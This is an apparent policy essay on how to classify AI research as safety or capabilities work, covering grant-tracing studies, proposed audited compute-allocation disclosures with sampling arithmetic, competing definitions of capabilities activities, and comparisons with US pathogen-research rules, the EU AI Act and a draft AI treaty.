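*The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) linked more than 365,000 grants that the NIH made over 27 years to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced papers that a patent later cited. The paper found no systematic relationship between whether a grant was basic or applied and whether patents cited its results. This is discouraging for anyone trying to sort research in advance by its likely uses.

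A patent's citation of a paper is weak evidence that the invention depended on it, though. Lawyers and patent examiners add some citations, and an inventor may cite a paper without having needed it. A citation also does not show what would have happened without the grant, which was the main point of disagreement about learning from human feedback.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a quirk in NIH's rules to estimate how public research funding affects company patenting. Scientific committees score applications on many diseases together, but each NIH institute pays for research on its own diseases until its money runs out. One application can therefore be funded while another with a similar score is not, for reasons that have little to do with their quality. By comparing research areas that were lucky and unlucky under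 these rules, they estimated that an extra $10 million of funding led to 2.7 more company patents. Roughly half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, and colleagues looked for surprises at an earlier stage. They compared the categories of NIH grants with those of the resulting papers and found that the papers often fell into unexpected categories.

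How often research appears to cross from one category to another depends partly on how narrow the categories are. With hundreds of disease categories, a small change of subject can count as a crossing, but it would not count under a scheme with only two categories. Classification errors can also look like crossings. Suppose that no research crosses between two categories, but a program mislabels 10% of grants and, independently, 10% of papers. A grant and its paper will then appear mismatched whenever exactly one of their labels is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

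### What a crossing means for AI

The medical studies make it likely that AI research will often cross categories too, but they aren't a good basis for estimating the rate, because studying a disease differs from studying a neural network and AI researchers may reuse each other's work more quickly.

Counts of crossings also don't measure harm. In 1969 the physiologist Graham Liggins was studying what starts labour in sheep when he noticed that lambs born early after steroid treatment had well-aerated lungs. His observation eventually led to a treatment for the lungs of premature babies, and nobody objects to that crossing. If alignment research speeds up capabilities, some people will object strongly and others will welcome it, and a count can't settle who is right. Counts don't measure size either, since a crossing that saves a company an afternoon counts the same as one that saves it a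 year.

### Tracing AI research

An AI version would first need records that link projects to later results. Citations between papers are easy to collect, but many are only passing mentions, such as in a list of related work, so reviewers would have to check whether the later team used a method or finding from the earlier paper. Fu and colleagues' test based on induction heads would count as such a use. Links between code libraries would reveal borrowing that is missing from the papers.

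Neither source shows much of what companies do in private, where a safety project may have its largest effect on capabilities. Evaluators working inside AI companies could learn more by following Hindsight, whose teams could interview engineers and see secret documents. The records they find will probably be uneven. The Hindsight team that studied the second Minuteman missile found that companies readily produced evidence of their own contributions, while government laboratories had lost staff and files. An AI company would presumably be quicker to find evidence that its safety research had made models safer than evidence that the research had made them more capable.

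The sample would have to include failed projects. The US Air Force never put its NAVAHO missile into service, yet the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering calls it a very prolific source of useful technology. An alignment project that fails to make models safer may likewise produce a training method that others use.

The funder would also have to set the period in advance. The table gives invented counts of later uses for the six projects in the portfolio and labels each project by the more common kind of use.

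| Project | Cost | Safety / capabilities uses by year 3 | Label | Safety / capabilities uses by year 10 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Preference training | 30 | 1 / 4 | capabilities | 12 / 8 | safety |
| B Internal circuits | 10 | 4 / 1 | safety | 6 / 9 | capabilities |
| C AI critics | 20 | 3 / 2 | safety | 5 / 15 | capabilities |
| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 10 | 5 / 0 | safety | 9 / 1 | safety |
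| E Practice environments for software | 25 | 0 / 5 | capabilities | 2 / 23 | capabilities |
| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | 0 / 0 | none yet | 2 / 8 | capabilities |
| **Safety total** | | | **40** | | **40** |

The safety total is 40 units both times, but project D is the only project counted in both. Preference training begins as a way to improve products and later becomes the basis of many safety techniques, while the work on critics and circuits begins as safety research and later counts as capabilities research. The total could therefore stay the same even if most of the individual labels changed.

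Finally, whoever classifies the research has to decide how to share credit. Splitting each project's cost in proportion to its uses would give a safety total of 36 units after three years and 39 after ten. This avoids labelling a project with 12 safety uses and 8 capabilities uses simply "safety", but it still treats all uses as equally important. Credit is also hard to share when one new model draws on four projects. Giving each project full credit would count one advance as four, while giving each a quarter would credit a project that supplied the central idea no more than one that supplied a minor fix.

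One aim of Project Hindsight was to create an index comparing the value of research with its cost. Its planners could not do this because more than 80% of the research events it studied had uses in more than one weapon system, and the improvements depended on the combined effect of many events.

### Audits and better forecasts

Funders can't use this method to choose projects, because the labels are only available years later, but they can apply it to past grants to see where their judgement went wrong.

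Suppose a funder gave each of 50 interpretability projects a 20% chance of mainly advancing capabilities, and an audit three years later finds that 20 of them did. The true rate looks more like 40%, and 20% is outside the margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. If the funder considers labeling capabilities research as safety research three times as bad as the reverse mistake, it would use the capabilities label whenever the chance is above 25%. The corrected estimate would therefore lead it to label a similar new project as capabilities research instead of safety research, or to ask the applicants to keep some results private.

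The correction holds only while new projects resemble the old ones, so the funder would need to repeat the audit. The funder could also track applications that narrowly missed funding. If the rejected teams' ideas turned up in new models as often as the funded teams' ideas, the grants probably made little difference to capabilities, even if the funded work was often cited.

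## Sorting a laboratory's computing time

Tracing what research led to takes years, but a regulator trying to slow AI development needs to know how a company used its chips last month. Several 2026 proposals would therefore have companies classify their chip-hours as they use them. Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project published the most detailed one in mid-November. They want companies to release audited reports of how they divide their compute, and then to move much of it away from capabilities research.

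### Why these proposals count chip-hours

Anthropic tracks its own compute partly because outsiders could check the figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A researcher can have an idea without leaving any record, but training a large model takes thousands of chips, which somebody has to buy, house and power. Gan cites earlier research on how much outsiders can learn from monitoring compute. They can verify limits on large training runs by monitoring chips, and cloud companies can see whether a job is training a model or running one. But cloud companies can't tell from this whether the training makes a model more capable or tests a defence.

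Enforcing rules that don't mention compute may require the same records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule about which models staff may use requires checking that the restricted models aren't running elsewhere. An auditor therefore has to establish that the visible chips did what the company reported and that there are no hidden ones.

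Lifland wants to slow the experiments that lead to better training methods as well as the large training runs that use them. If a regulator delays only the training runs, researchers keep improving their methods, and the unused improvements accumulate as a "software overhang". Progress may then jump when training resumes, and rivals can steal the improvements in the meantime. Anthropic recently decided to postpone its next pretraining run (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Lifland estimates that a six-week postponement, with other research continuing, sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

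### From a log to a published report

Dean and Larsen's procedure begins with a database of every workload, meaning every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records who ran the job, on what type of chip, when, and for how many chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, other jobs that it started, and any AI agent that started it |
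| Serving customers | Model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the material feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model, amount of text, transcript, and which workloads it monitored |

The company would leave out transcripts where it has agreed not to keep a customer's data. The links between jobs are needed because the same model can do very different work. A coding agent might fix the payroll software in the morning and launch a series of training experiments in the afternoon, and an auditor could identify the afternoon's hours as research only from the record of what the agent launched.

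The next step is to convert the hours into a common unit, such as the work an Nvidia H100 chip does in an hour. Suppose a company gives its safety teams 1,000 hours on H100s and its capabilities teams 1,000 hours on a newer chip that does 2.5 times as much work. Safety gets half of the raw hours but only 29% of the compute (1,000 of 3,500 H100-hours). A count of raw hours would have overstated the share of compute that went to OpenAI's superalignment team, which reportedly worked on the company's oldest hardware. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, because a company could otherwise choose ratios that suited it.

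AI systems and people then sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that helps with these. The company also estimates how many of its chips are idle, for instance because they are spares, have broken down or have just arrived. The shares then add up to 100%, so the company has to claim any downtime explicitly instead of leaving a gap that others might assume was downtime.

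Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks in a report verified by an independent auditor. Each report would include the division of compute, the methods behind it, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects picked at random. Companies could start by putting the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Dean and Larsen would like to move them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check their own figures much more carefully.

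### An example of the figures

Dean and Larsen illustrate the reports with figures for an invented company before and after it shifts its compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the material feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **All capabilities work** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
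| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row is there because a company can train its next model on its customers' conversations, or on reworded versions of them. In that case, the chips that produced those conversations were also producing training data.

Of the 46 percentage points that leave capabilities work, 32 go to customers and 7 go to non-capabilities research. The company would therefore sell much more of its compute, which makes the shift easier to afford. Safety research gains fewer points, but its share of research compute rises from 6% (4 of 68 points) to 37% (11 of 30).

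### Which work counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. Taken literally, this rule is very strict, because almost anything a company learns about its models could help somebody improve them a little. But elsewhere in the proposal they describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" side effects on capabilities, which allows for small effects. They admit they have no crisp definition and argue they don't need one, as long as companies can't get large capability gains out of the exempt compute.

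Westover and Sheffield, who published their definition of "capabilities activities" on the same day as Dean and Larsen's proposal, set it three requirements:

1. A substantial cut in the compute spent on these activities should slow AI progress substantially.
2. This should stay true when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
3. The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts mostly agree about what it covers.

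The third requirement is easier to meet than it may seem, because experts only have to agree on how to classify an activity, not on how much it helps capabilities. Two experts might disagree about whether practice on software tasks makes a model better at other work and still agree that the definition covers project E.

Calling everything a company does "capabilities" would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield exempt some work, both to leave compute for safety and because giving outside customers access spreads power and shows the public what the models can do. They don't claim to measure whether an activity improves capabilities, which they consider infeasible, and in doubtful cases they would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, so the classification of those activities hardly matters.

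Westover and Sheffield's exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". On a plain reading, work is narrow if its results are of little use for building a better general model. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would be narrow safety work, and fitting a chatbot to one airline's booking system would be narrow product work. Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both exemptions if they cause too many disputes.

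These rules apply to chip-hours, but the invented portfolio's project costs also include salaries. The next table therefore gives each project an invented share of the portfolio's compute. Project E's share of the compute is larger than its share of the money, because training agents on long tasks takes many chips, while project F uses almost no compute. The entries for narrow work are judgements based on the plain reading above.

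| Project | Share of chip-hours | Any positive effect counts | Minimal effects allowed | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Preference training | 30 | capabilities | capabilities | capabilities |
| B Internal circuits | 6 | capabilities | exempt | exempt (narrow safety) |
| C AI critics | 20 | capabilities | capabilities | capabilities |
| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 6 | exempt | exempt | exempt (narrow safety) |
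| E Practice environments for software | 37 | capabilities | capabilities | capabilities |
| F Theory of generalisation | 1 | capabilities | exempt | negligible |
| **Capabilities total** | **100** | **94** | **87** | **87** |

The totals are close, but the compute left for exempt research more than doubles, from 6 units under the literal rule to 13 under the others. Whether a company under a tight limit could keep studying its models' internal circuits would depend on the word "any".

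Project A belongs in Westover and Sheffield's total. A model that follows instructions better is more useful for nearly every task, including AI research, so instruction training isn't narrow. Westover and Sheffield also prefer counting too much to counting too little, which is another reason to include it. A company would contest this project more than any other. It could argue that instruction training is product development because it makes a chatbot more pleasant to use without teaching it anything new. If the auditor agreed, the total would fall from 87 to 57.

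A log of workloads makes it easier to judge each use of project C's critics separately, because it lists checking code and cleaning training data as different entries. The hours spent training the critics would still be disputed, since both uses depend on that training.

Classifying research by declared purpose would count projects A to D, which use 62 units of compute, as alignment research. All the versions here are far stricter and exempt at most 12 of those units. A company that had promised to devote a quarter of its compute to safety could meet the promise under the declared-purpose definition and fall far short under the stricter ones, without changing its work.

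### What companies have measured

Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in September 2026, days after Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. It reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety over one week. Dean and Larsen's "before" example also has a figure of 6%, but they count only research with minimal effects on capabilities, whereas Anthropic counted safety work. If half of Anthropic's safety compute went to mixed projects such as A and C, its figure would be 3% under their rule. If another 6% of its research compute went to mixed work filed under other headings, counting that work as safety would bring the figure to 12%.

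A single week may also be unrepresentative, because a company can move its chips between uses. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute in a company filing as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company with such a pool could run most of its safety experiments in the week it measures, even without intending to mislead anyone. Reports covering every fortnight would remove that problem. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate on slowing down.

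Company accounts provide a rougher check, because they measure spending rather than compute and don't separate safety from capabilities. Gan reports that, according to one leading AI company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan's starting assumption was 55%, and the share in Dean and Larsen's example is 79%.

For a wider comparison, outsiders have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers how much compute five large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) use for research, training and serving models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates concern the compute each company uses, which can differ a good deal from what it owns because some companies mainly rent chips. Such estimates can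 show whether a company's reported total is plausible, but not whether a research job was about safety.

### What a sample of 30 projects can show

Readers can check the 30 project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's reports for capabilities work that a company has wrongly labelled as exempt. The auditor picks the projects at random, weighted by compute, so a project with ten times the chip-hours of another is ten times as likely to be picked in each draw.

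Sampling projects in proportion to their compute matters when they differ greatly in size. Suppose a company has 100 exempt projects, and one of them uses half of the exempt compute. An auditor who picked 30 projects with equal chances would miss the big one 70% of the time. If the auditor picks in proportion to compute, each draw has a 50% chance of selecting it, and 30 draws will almost certainly include it.

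Now let q be the share of exempt compute that the company has mislabelled. Each draw finds a correctly labelled project with probability 1 − q, so the chance that all 30 are correct is (1 − q)³⁰. To find the largest q that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After a clean sample, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the company has mislabelled no more than about 9.5% of its exempt compute. If the true share were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty. Larger samples lower the limit:

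| Projects sampled, with no mislabelling found | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single mislabelled project among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

Whether 9.5% is acceptable depends on how much compute is exempt. In Dean and Larsen's "after" example, non-capabilities research gets 11% of the company's compute, so up to 1 percentage point could be hidden capabilities work, which is small compared with the 20% the company openly reports for capabilities. Under the AI Futures Project's earlier plan, with 25% for safety research and only 5% for capabilities, up to 2.4 points could be hidden with the same sample, equal to almost half the permitted capabilities work.

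Repeated samples are more likely to catch mislabelling. If a company has mislabelled 5% of its exempt compute, one sample of 30 has a 21% chance of missing it, but three in a row have a 1% chance of all missing it. This assumes that each sample is a fresh draw and that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description. The second assumption is weaker, because the company writes the descriptions. If readers recognise only half of the mislabelled projects, the limit for a clean sample of 30 doubles to 19%. Sampling logged projects also cannot reveal chips that are missing from the log.

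### Loopholes and stronger audits

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company gains little by cheating while its reports are only for information. Once the reports are used to limit its research, a successful trick could be worth months of progress, and the company would be under great pressure to find one.

The loopholes Dean and Larsen worry about most include using compute outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work. A company can do both without telling an outright lie, since staff can let work drift to wherever the rules are weakest. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company does neither, so that a company doing either would be making a false statement. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

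Serving customers is another weak point, because it is the largest exempt category in the "after" example. An outside firm might buy access to a company's models, use them to produce training data, and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project proposed in its August plan that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It thought protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if penalties were harsh, but preferred to have auditors inside the company as well.

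Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is an estimate for a design that nobody has yet tested against a company with something to hide. The estimate covers both mislabelling and hidden compute. A sample of 49 projects with none mislabelled would be enough to bring the limit on mislabelling down to 6%, but it would not account for hidden compute.

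Any such error rate needs a denominator, as a safety quota does. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports using 20% of its compute for capabilities might be using up to 21.2%. If it means 6 percentage points of all compute, the company might be using up to 26%. A company limited to 5% could then be using 11%, more than twice what the rule allows, so tight limits need much better audits than loose ones.

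### How much a cap would slow AI

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

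A cap on the percentage of compute used for capabilities research allows more of that research as companies buy more chips. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months. If the company cut its capabilities share from 66% to 15%, it would return to its original number of chip-hours for capabilities research after about 13 months. Without the cap, it would by then have over four times as many, so the cap would still slow the company. A regulator who wanted to hold research at a fixed level would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount of compute.

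A common objection is that a clever idea needs hardly any compute. Westover and Sheffield's rule would ignore the hours spent on project F, although a good theory of generalisation could improve every later model. If ideas drive progress, a cap on chips restricts the wrong thing.

The usual answer is that researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, this takes the form of an equation by Ryan Greenblatt:

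software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes the work of both people and AI systems. If labour stayed the same, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of a company's total would slow progress to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51%, of its previous rate. But labour that was 3.4 times as productive would make up the whole loss. AI agents might provide that increase, but they need chips too. Dean and Larsen count those chips as capabilities compute, so the cap would limit the number of agents but would not stop each one from improving.

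There is some evidence about which input has mattered more. METR, the evaluator that works inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's AI research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Once he allows for this, AI's share falls below 50%, which he counts in favour of limiting research compute. His conclusion depends on how much of the extra compute one credits to AI, since by his account AI was the reason for buying it.

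### Confidentiality

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how much an outside evaluator could publish. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

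Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss, because spreading its best methods would speed up its competitors, and a slowdown is supposed to do the opposite. Compute reports should suffer less from this problem, because a table with seven percentages gives away little. Descriptions of 30 projects might give away a lot, though, and companies would probably ask to redact the most interesting ones, which are also the ones where the public most needs to see why the work was exempt. An auditor could read the full descriptions privately and publish only the number of disputed labels. The auditor would have to use judgement, and the public would have to trust it. In METR's case, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see all of it.

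### Rules that avoid classifying compute

The main alternative to a cap is a delay before companies may use new models for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect later, when AI does more of the research and using an older model is a greater handicap. In August, the AI Futures Project had already described this as a weakness of caps, because a fixed cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, and extra time is more valuable when they are dangerous. Elifland and romeo think the two policies are so close that they would back whichever has a clearly better chance of adoption.

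A delay still requires auditors to classify what staff do with the new model, and it relies on the same compute records as a cap.

Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers caps. One argument for caps, from the August plan, is that they treat all companies alike, whereas a government could use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company it disliked.

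OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that would not require classifying research. They would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on it would therefore not restrict Project E, which trains software agents at that later stage and is the clearest capabilities project in the portfolio under every rule for sorting compute.

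## Legal rules that restrict or exempt research

A legal label has to meet some demands that matter much less in statistics, because mistakes can have more serious consequences. In statistical reporting, a company that disagrees with an auditor about how to label a training job can argue its case in the next report. If a law depends on the label, a mistake can end a project, and the researcher who made it can lose years of funding or even face prosecution.

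Researchers need to be able to tell how a law classifies their work before they start, which makes it hard to base the law on measured effects or later consequences. The law should also treat everyone who does the same research alike, or the research will move to whichever laboratories it leaves out. People who think an official has misclassified their work need a way to appeal, and the classification has to be hard to evade, even for companies that would gain a lot by doing so.

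It is hard to write a rule restricting research that is both predictable and difficult to evade. A short list of forbidden experiments is easy to look up, but researchers can often find a similar experiment that isn't on it. A ban on dangerous results is harder to evade, but it is also harder to predict which experiments it covers. The US government has tried both approaches with research on dangerous pathogens.

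### From a list of germs to a list of results

Research is "dual-use" if people could use its results for harm as well as good. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers studying the virus voluntarily stopped work until early 2013 because of the controversy.

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use biology in 2012, with a two-part test. A project needed extra review if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, and if people could reasonably expect it to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Anyone could check the first part quickly, and only people who worked with a listed agent or toxin had to use judgement on the second.

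A team could still make an unlisted virus more dangerous without triggering this review. Guidance in 2017 partly filled that gap by covering enhanced germs that could cause a pandemic, but the rules applied only to federally funded research. Boston University officials said one of their disputed experiments fell outside the rules for this reason, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

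The White House's May 2024 policy broadly kept the two-part structure but covered more agents and effects. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but criticised the government for not telling the public which risky studies it was reviewing.

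That policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The same month, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it and to suspend research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts called the order's wording vague and overly broad.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), drops the list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The new definition still has two parts. The research must involve one of seven outcomes, which closely follow the seven effects of 2012, and it must be research that "could result in significant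 negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or trade losses for farmers.

Dropping the list of existing germs allowed the policy to cover "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. But every biologist who works with something harmful now has to make the judgement that the 2012 policy required of relatively few.

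The definition also classifies research by its purpose, its results and its predicted results. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. Declaring a harmless aim therefore doesn't exempt a researcher, who can do forbidden research by accident.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher first decides whether a project meets the definition and confirms the answer in writing. An official at the university or company certifies the application. If the project might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher analyse its risks and benefits. The funding agency then checks the answers and sends doubtful projects to a single government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

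Research that meets the definition gets no federal money. Research that only might produce a listed outcome can go ahead if the review body is satisfied that the experiments will stay outside the definition. "Might" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. That phrase is a verbal version of the threshold p from the earlier error rule. If one expert takes it to mean 2% and another 20%, they will send different projects for review.

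The review body may audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers declare harmless each year, so someone who makes three false declarations has at least a 42% chance (0.75³) of escaping an audit. The penalties partly compensate for this. After a violation, researchers and their institutions can lose their current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. If their work may have met the definition, researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. They risk the same penalties if they fail to recognise that their work has met the definition.

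Heavy penalties combined with vague wording can stop harmless research. Suppose a project is worth one year of funding to a laboratory, and being found in violation would cost it five years of funding. The laboratory should drop the project if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that officials will find a violation, even if it is certain that the work is safe. The policy has no procedure for appealing such a finding, though researchers may be able to challenge it under general laws on government decisions.

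The policy restricts only research that the government pays for, and encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that it needs further legislation to stop such research everywhere. A similar condition on AI grants would miss most research on leading models, because companies pay for it themselves.

The policy also generally exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, until someone plans to make them. Nearly all AI research is computational, so the same exemption would leave almost nothing to regulate. The closest equivalent for AI would exempt theory and small experiments until someone applied them to a large model.

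### The dispute over 40 suspended projects

Agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, in 2025 because they might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The new policy keeps these suspensions, made under a 2025 order, in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up review procedures. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days and 180 days.

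NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit ban on research that can "significantly endanger American lives". Officials emphasise the harm the research could do if it went wrong. Critics object to applying the policy to tuberculosis research, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the disasters the policy is meant to prevent. Huxiu reports that officials also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

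A rule can be reasonable even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose only one of the 40 projects was dangerous. Suspending all of them would still make sense if missing a dangerous project were more than 39 times as bad as stopping a safe one. A pandemic could easily be that bad. The same argument is harder to make for AI research if each capabilities project brings dangerous systems only slightly closer, although many such projects together could matter a great deal.

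But the calculation also has to include the benefits lost when safe research stops. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, says that shutting down the categories in the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Infectious disease experts raised the same concern about preparedness in Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). By its own terms, the policy does not prohibit essential medical products, and a footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible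 harm. These provisions make the ban more selective, but researchers then have to predict how someone else will weigh the benefits and harms.

The new policy is broader than the one issued two years earlier, in 2024. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, applauded parts of the 2024 policy but thinks the government intends the new one to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch's view is more telling because he wants strict controls, yet he is less sure what the new policy means than he was about the old one. He said that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

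### Exemptions that depend on the setting

Lawmakers can also avoid judging what research will lead to by exempting it according to where it happens or what happens to the results.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on other AI systems before they go on the market or into service, though not tests in real-world conditions. Universities and companies both qualify for this second exemption and can usually tell in advance whether it applies.

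The exemption does not depend on how risky the research is. A company building practice environments to make its next model more capable is as exempt as a team looking for hidden goals in a model, and the Act applies to neither until someone puts the results to use. This makes sense if most harm comes from products, but not if the main danger arises inside the company. The hardest case is an unreleased model that helps its own developers with their research, because the company is then using the model as well as studying it.

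US export controls exclude "fundamental research", which covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exclusion goes back to NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, when officials worried that American science was helping the Soviet Union. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify research if national security required control.

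Current US export rules exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. They may then need a licence to share controlled technology with foreign colleagues, even inside the United States.

For AI, this test could reward the wrong behaviour. A team keeps the exclusion if it publishes a much more efficient training method, but may lose it if it agrees to keep the method secret for national security reasons. A funder that asks grantees to withhold results that could speed up AI would have to check that the request doesn't make them lose the exclusion.

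### A draft treaty that restricts AI research

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter rule. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would last until people could safely build superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

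The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². It allows groups of up to 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to remain outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues also restrict research because better methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a result that once took 10²⁴ operations would take 1/81 as many, so sixteen chips that originally needed two years could produce it in about nine days.

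The restricted research falls into four categories:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required
- methods for training AI across scattered sites or avoiding the treaty's limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. An international technical body would divide the restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must stop. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

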